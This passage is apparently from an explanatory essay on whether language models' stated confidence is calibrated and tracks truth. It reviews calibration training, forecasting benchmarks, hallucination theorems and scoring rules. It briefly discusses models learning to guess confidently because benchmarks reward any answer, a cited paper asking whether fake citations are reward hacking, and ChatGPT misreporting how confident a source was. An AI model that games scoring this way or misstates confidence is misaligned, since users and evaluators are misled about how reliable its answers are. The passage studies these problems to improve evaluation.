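Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10% earns −0.01. As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its true chance $q$ of being right, which earns it $q^2$ on average. Since this average rises with $q$, the model can't gain by giving wrong answers on purpose and stating low confidence in them.

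Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on maths problems and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions. CalibSFT, in the last row, is a preparatory stage they propose.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.72 | 59.3% | 0.469 | 0.66 | 45.4% |
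| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.73 | 64.2% | 0.515 | 0.64 | 43.9% |
| Reward with the Brier score | 0.145 | 0.82 | 65.3% | 0.312 | 0.69 | 44.0% |
| CalibSFT, then the Brier reward | 0.086 | 0.86 | 67.2% | 0.182 | 0.71 | 45.7% |

The Brier reward more than halved the calibration error on maths without reducing accuracy. It helped less on other subjects, where the calibration error was still 0.312.

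Wang and colleagues trace the remaining error to the figures that models state before this training. In three models, including Qwen3 8B, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers mostly got high figures too. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model actually produces. If the model states figure $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, earns an average of $u_i$ when it does, and earns $J$ on average overall, then training pushes the score of that figure up or down by an amount proportional to

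$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a model answers 30% of a group of problems correctly, but states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 30% confidence the other time. Training pushes the model toward the better figure, 30%, with a strength of only about 0.004. If the model stated the two figures equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

After training with the Brier reward, the model still tended to state one of a few high confidence figures. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Wang and colleagues report that discrimination did not improve during training. In their final tests, however, the AUROC on maths was 0.82, against 0.72 for the original model, so the reward seems to have done more than lower the model's average confidence.

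CalibSFT shows the model examples with a wide range of figures before the reinforcement learning starts. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give every response a target halfway between the model's success rate $q_x$ on that question and the correctness $z$ of the response:

$$c^* = 0.5\,q_x + 0.5\,z$$

If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right responses get a target confidence of 0.65 and its wrong ones 0.15, so the average across all responses is still 0.30. The researchers pick equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong responses, but it learns its reasoning only from the right ones. Without the later reinforcement learning, CalibSFT lowered the AUROC on subjects other than maths from 0.66 to 0.61.

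A smaller experiment failed because its training data had too few low confidence targets. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions but got 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, while a probe on its last layer reached 0.805. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on errors.

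The AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, and the plan's rule in that case was to stop. The filter had removed 893 questions, mostly ones the model never got right. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% every time.

Cacioli then removed the filter, an unplanned change whose result Cacioli describes as exploratory, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come from the format of the examples. The model now almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. The percentages had become useful for sorting answers, but they were not reliable as probabilities. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before the training.

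### Forecasts

Models may have seen the answers to trivia and maths questions in training, as some apparently had with the life tables, but they can't have seen the results of future events. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) therefore uses such events in its FutureEval benchmark. Models and people give probabilities for questions about politics, science and other subjects, and Metaculus scores the forecasts once the answers are known.

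*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.935$). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

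This is good evidence that AI systems can now produce useful probabilities about open questions. It is less direct evidence about calibration, because a forecaster can also score well by separating likely events from unlikely ones. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 30 events a 90% chance, about 27 should happen, but 24 would not be very surprising.

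The result also applies only to the best systems. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four professionals each beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times describes how the leading developers combine models from several companies, have them debate the question, and rerun the system on past events to learn from its mistakes. A forecast of 70% from such a system is based on much more analysis than the same forecast from a chatbot in a single reply. Even so, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, notes that forecasting agents are "sometimes too confident in their reasoning".

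### Words such as "probably"

Models often express confidence in words, so relying on it also requires knowing what the words mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 expressions of uncertainty. A typical item was "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", followed by a question about how likely Sonia thinks rain is. Individuals gave different numbers, but the group ordered the expressions consistently. Seven of the ten models tested gave numbers much like people's.

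The models were supposed to rate the speaker's confidence, but they did worse when they could tell whether the statement was true. Their own information influenced their ratings far more than people's knowledge influenced theirs. In June 2024, for example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called a claim "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination is connected to autism, ChatGPT mentioned only a "possible link". The second headline may mislead readers less about vaccines, but it misreports how confident the scientists in the passage were. Readers of a model's summary therefore can't be sure whether a word like "possible" expresses the source's uncertainty or the model's.

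### What "90% sure" is worth

In some of Michael and colleagues' tests, a model's average stated confidence was close to 90%. The share of right answers in those tests ranged from about a third to nearly all:

| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SAT reading passages | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | Science trivia | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True-or-false trivia | 92.0% | 84.3% |
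| Claude Haiku 3 | True-or-false trivia | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Rating proposed answers | 88.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logic puzzles | 88.8% | 33.7% |

These are averages over many figures, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when a model states exactly 90%. On questions that are easy for the model, 90% is often too low. On general trivia, roughly 80% of answers given with that confidence have been correct. On problems beyond the model's ability, the figure has been a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, and the user may not know which problems those are. Confidence stated by large reasoning models deserves more trust than confidence stated by small chat models, whose figures may hardly change from one question to the next.

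Someone who uses the same model for the same kind of task can get a better guide by checking a sample of its answers. If 75 of 100 answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right, the user can read "90%" as about 75% from then on. This correction may fail if the model, prompt or subject changes.

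## What good calibration shows about a model's relation to truth

When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains on 70% of those days, the forecaster seems to know something about the weather. It is tempting to reason in the same way about a language model whose confidence matches its accuracy, and to conclude that the model tracks truth. Tracking truth means here that the model's confidence in a statement depends on whether the statement is true. The conclusion needs four further premises:

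1. The model's confidence separates true statements from false ones.
2. The confidence reflects the model's own reliability, not that of the people whose writing it imitates.
3. The match between confidence and accuracy extends beyond the questions in the test.
4. The confidence matches the facts, not just how often texts assert something.

### Calibration without discrimination

Kalai and Vempala describe a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, Model A gave ten statements a confidence of 0.7 each, so its confidence scores couldn't help anyone tell which of them were true.

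Bayes's theorem shows how much a calibrated confidence reveals about a single statement. If $b$ is the share of true statements in the test, then

$$\frac{\Pr(c \mid \text{true})}{\Pr(c \mid \text{false})} = \frac{c/(1-c)}{b/(1-b)}$$

The left side compares how often the model gives a confidence of $c$ to true statements and to false ones. If the overall share of true statements is $b = 0.7$, a confidence of 0.7 is equally common in both groups, so it gives no information about whether a statement is true. A confidence of 0.9 is about 3.9 times as common among the true statements. A calibrated confidence is therefore informative only to the extent that it differs from $b$.

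Even good discrimination may come from recognising something simpler than truth. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 arithmetic questions right and 10 of 100 history questions. It states 90% confidence in every arithmetic answer and 10% in every history answer. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90, but it only needs to recognise the subject. Its confidence does not distinguish the ten wrong arithmetic answers from the 90 right ones. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is a stricter test because it holds difficulty constant.

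Calibration error alone can favour a useless model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their 2025 paper, that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the largest error possible.

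### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Suppose a model learns from the writings of a careful doctor, who is right 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. If the model copies both her answers and her percentages, it will be calibrated too, but the percentages will still come from her judgement. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) therefore warn in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a calibrated model may still misrepresent its internal states.

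Confidence copied from people will differ from confidence based on the model's own reliability on questions where the model's strengths differ from people's. GPT-3, which Lin and colleagues studied, did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on sums such as 2 × 3 × 7. Suppose people get 40% of the security questions and 95% of the sums right, while the model gets 80% and 20%. If the model copies people's confidence, it will state about 40% for the security questions and 95% for the sums, but if its confidence is based on its own reliability, it will state about 80% and 20%.

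Researchers can also give the model new skills or information. If they train it to multiply, its confidence in its answers should rise, even though people write about multiplication as they did before. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their model an article containing the answer and its P(IK) rose.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. The target for each question was GPT-3's own accuracy on questions of that type, so copying human confidence would not have worked. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. The calibration error in this table is similar to ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers:

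| Source of confidence | Brier score, several answers | Calibration error, several answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Output probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Output probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
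| The same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On questions with several answers, GPT-3's stated confidence was clearly better than the alternatives. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a constant confidence level, and its calibration error was more than twice that of the constant. GPT-3 had learned something about its own abilities, but this carried over only partly to new questions.

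The language model may also have learned which questions were hard for it rather than which answers were wrong. Every question of one type had the same target confidence, so Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target if most such products are hard. To check whether obvious signs of difficulty could explain the results, they tested a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did worse than stated confidence on both tests, but the Brier scores were close on the questions with several answers, at 0.297 for the simple model and 0.290 for stated confidence.

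A model with access to its own uncertainty should also be able to name the other answers to which it gives substantial probability. Freiberger (2025), in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, reports that Sinead Williamson and colleagues tested this on 20 models. The models' summaries of their uncertainty mentioned arbitrary alternatives instead of those answers. So a model can state a sensible percentage without being able to describe the uncertainty behind it. The researchers did find fairly simple ways to improve the summaries.

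### How the choice of questions matters

A model answers 100 geography questions and 100 law questions, stating either 90% or 50% confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Right in geography | Right in law | Right in both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| 50% | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

Over all 200 questions the model is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence also helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. But its average confidence is 70% in both subjects, while it gets 85% of the geography questions right and 55% of the law questions. It is underconfident in geography and overconfident in law, with an ECE of 0.15 in each. These errors cancel only because the test has equal numbers of geography and law questions. If four fifths of the questions were about geography, the same model would have an overall ECE of 0.09.

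This happened in Lin and colleagues' experiment. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the types of question used for training and 65% on those with several right answers. It had learned confidence levels that suited the harder training questions, so it was underconfident on the easier ones.

Requiring calibration on every set of questions would be too strict. A set can consist of questions chosen because models get them wrong, as in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and only a model with full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one could be calibrated on every such set. A claim that a model is calibrated should therefore specify the questions. Calibration is better evidence of a general ability if the questions cover many subjects and differ from those used in training.

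### Matching texts instead of facts

In the Great Wall example, a base model gave a popular falsehood 70% confidence because 70% of the passages asserted it. Common mistakes can also weaken confidence in a right answer. In Freiberger's simplified example, texts that wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia could lower a model's confidence in Canberra.

Such confidence matches the text, but whether it also matches the facts depends on how often popular claims are true. Suppose ten claims are each asserted in 70% of the relevant passages and denied in the rest. A model that gives each claim a probability of 0.7 is calibrated on the facts if seven of them are true. If only four are true, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, although it predicts the text equally well. Either way, its confidence doesn't separate the true claims from the false ones, because it is the same for all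 ten.

A model that follows majority opinion will look well calibrated on subjects where the majority is right about as often as its size suggests, for example where beliefs held by 80% of people are true about 80% of the time. To tell such a model from one that tracks truth, a test must include popular falsehoods as well as equally popular truths.

### Why calibrated text predictors must make errors

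A model that predicts text well may say false things even when every statement in its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must sometimes do so.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It uses a special sense of calibration, in which the statements that a model generates with a certain probability must appear about that often in real text. The reasoning can be put in three steps:

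1. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training posts state a fact that appears nowhere else in the collection. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then gives the next post about a 20% chance of stating a fact that is not in the collection.
2. To be calibrated, the model must also produce unseen statements about 20% of the time.
3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and there are far more false ones than true ones. Nearly all of the new statements it produces will therefore be false.

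With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, the theorem guarantees that

$$\text{false statements} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where the left side is the share of the model's statements that are false, $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by $n$. If $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.2, there are a million documents and each fact has a million false alternatives, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 19% of such statements wrong.

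This version of the theorem isn't useful for birthdays. Each birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues replaced that term with one that equals 2/364, or about 0.005, and extended the theorem to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in training text, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Titles of books and articles also usually appear more than once, but models have often made up titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

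It also does not show that all language models must make errors. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a related proof that a program cannot learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, but can once experts supply labelled errors. Post-training can provide the labelled errors that pre-training on accurate text lacks.

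Experiments broadly support the link between calibration and errors. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the link's strength varied considerably with the model and the data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving some training examples extra weight, and that this reduced hallucinations by up to 40%.

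Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under similar assumptions that any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

These results depend on the assumption that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for statements about what strangers ate for lunch, but it rules out a model working out which new statements are true. The theorem therefore can't show that models fail to track truth where the training text contains evidence. Das and Srivastava also stress that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text can produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact.

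The theorem shows that predicting text well and avoiding falsehoods are different goals. It doesn't rule out well-calibrated confidence in answers, as the earlier example of an obscure person's birthday shows.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for that answer. A penalty for errors would change the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a 30% chance of being right can expect a guess to earn

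$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times L$$

In general, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$:

| Penalty for an error | Guessing pays above | Expected score of a guess at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. These are the percentages, first with the questions alone and then with a note that only right answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure:

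| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, questions alone | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, questions alone | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When the prompt contains only the questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. With a 1-point penalty for each error, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, scoring −0.05 points per question to o4-mini's −0.56. GPT-5-mini also has higher accuracy when both models are instructed to guess.

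Kalai and colleagues therefore propose including the scoring rule in each test question. They tried this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

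All four models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, and without the safeguard, they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom say how serious an error would be, which limits what such tests show about everyday use.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) replies that their analysis names two causes of false answers, lack of knowledge and rewards for not abstaining, but does not separate them by experiment. The paper sets out to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model has similarly little knowledge in both cases, but the honest answer differs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would add a calibration score to every benchmark, which they consider compatible with penalties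 for errors.

If scoring rules encourage guessing, a model that gives a confident wrong answer may still have had information about its own uncertainty. It may have learned that giving any answer scores better than giving none.

### The case for some tracking of truth

Calibration is much better evidence about a model's relation to truth when the model's confidence also separates right from wrong answers to the same question, stays accurate on new subjects and determines when the model declines to answer. A constant confidence could not separate the answers. Confidence copied from people would be wrong on subjects where the model's strengths differ from theirs, and a percentage that the model merely recites would not affect when it answers. If a model's confidence does all three, the simplest remaining explanation is that something in the model varies with whether its answers are true.

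GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that it mostly declined to answer questions it would have got wrong. Given only the questions, it answered 36.8% of them and got 43% of those answers right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the additional ones were right. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that abstaining reduces hallucinations only if a model does it in the right cases. However, GPT-5-mini may just have recognised obscure questions, which requires knowledge of its own limits but not the ability to tell a true answer from a false one.

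A mathematical argument also supports the inference. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They test this classifier on an equal mix of valid texts and random errors, and prove that

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in the text the model generates, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and possible errors, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. They use this to show that a model must generate errors when validity is hard to judge. Rearranged, it also sets a limit on the classifier's errors:

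$$\text{err}_{\text{class}} \leq \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta\right)$$

If 4% of what a model generates is wrong and the other two terms are 0.01 each, the classifier's error rate is at most 3%. A well-calibrated model that rarely states falsehoods must therefore assign probabilities that separate valid statements from random errors.

The link between calibration and discrimination is real, but it also depends on the low error rate, and random errors are mostly easy to reject. A model could give low probabilities to 363 wrong birthdays and still rate the one wrong date that many websites repeat above the correct one. The argument also applies only to errors as the framework defines them, so if the training text contains falsehoods, separating valid statements from errors is not the same as separating truth from falsehood.

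### What the three views predict

A set of claims that all appear in 70% of the relevant texts, half of them true and half false, would help to separate two of the views:

| Test | If models represent truth | If models only follow text |
|---|---|---|
| Equally popular true and false claims | Higher confidence in the true ones, where the texts contain other evidence | About 70% confidence in all of them |
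| Right and wrong answers to one question | Higher confidence in the right ones, even if they are less common in text | Higher confidence in the more common ones |
| New subjects | Confidence still separates right from wrong | Confidence fails where familiar wording is a poor guide |

Poorly calibrated stated confidence would not show that a model fails to represent truth, because a stated percentage may leave out information that a probe can read from the activations, as Miao and Ungar found in small models. Good calibration on ordinary text also would not show that a model represents truth, since pre-training produces that calibration by matching frequencies.

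The view that nobody can yet measure models' beliefs is compatible with any result on these tests. Keeling and Street could accept that a model's confidence tracks truth in every row of the table, but they would still ask for evidence that the number came from a degree of belief rather than from some other process that happens to be reliable.
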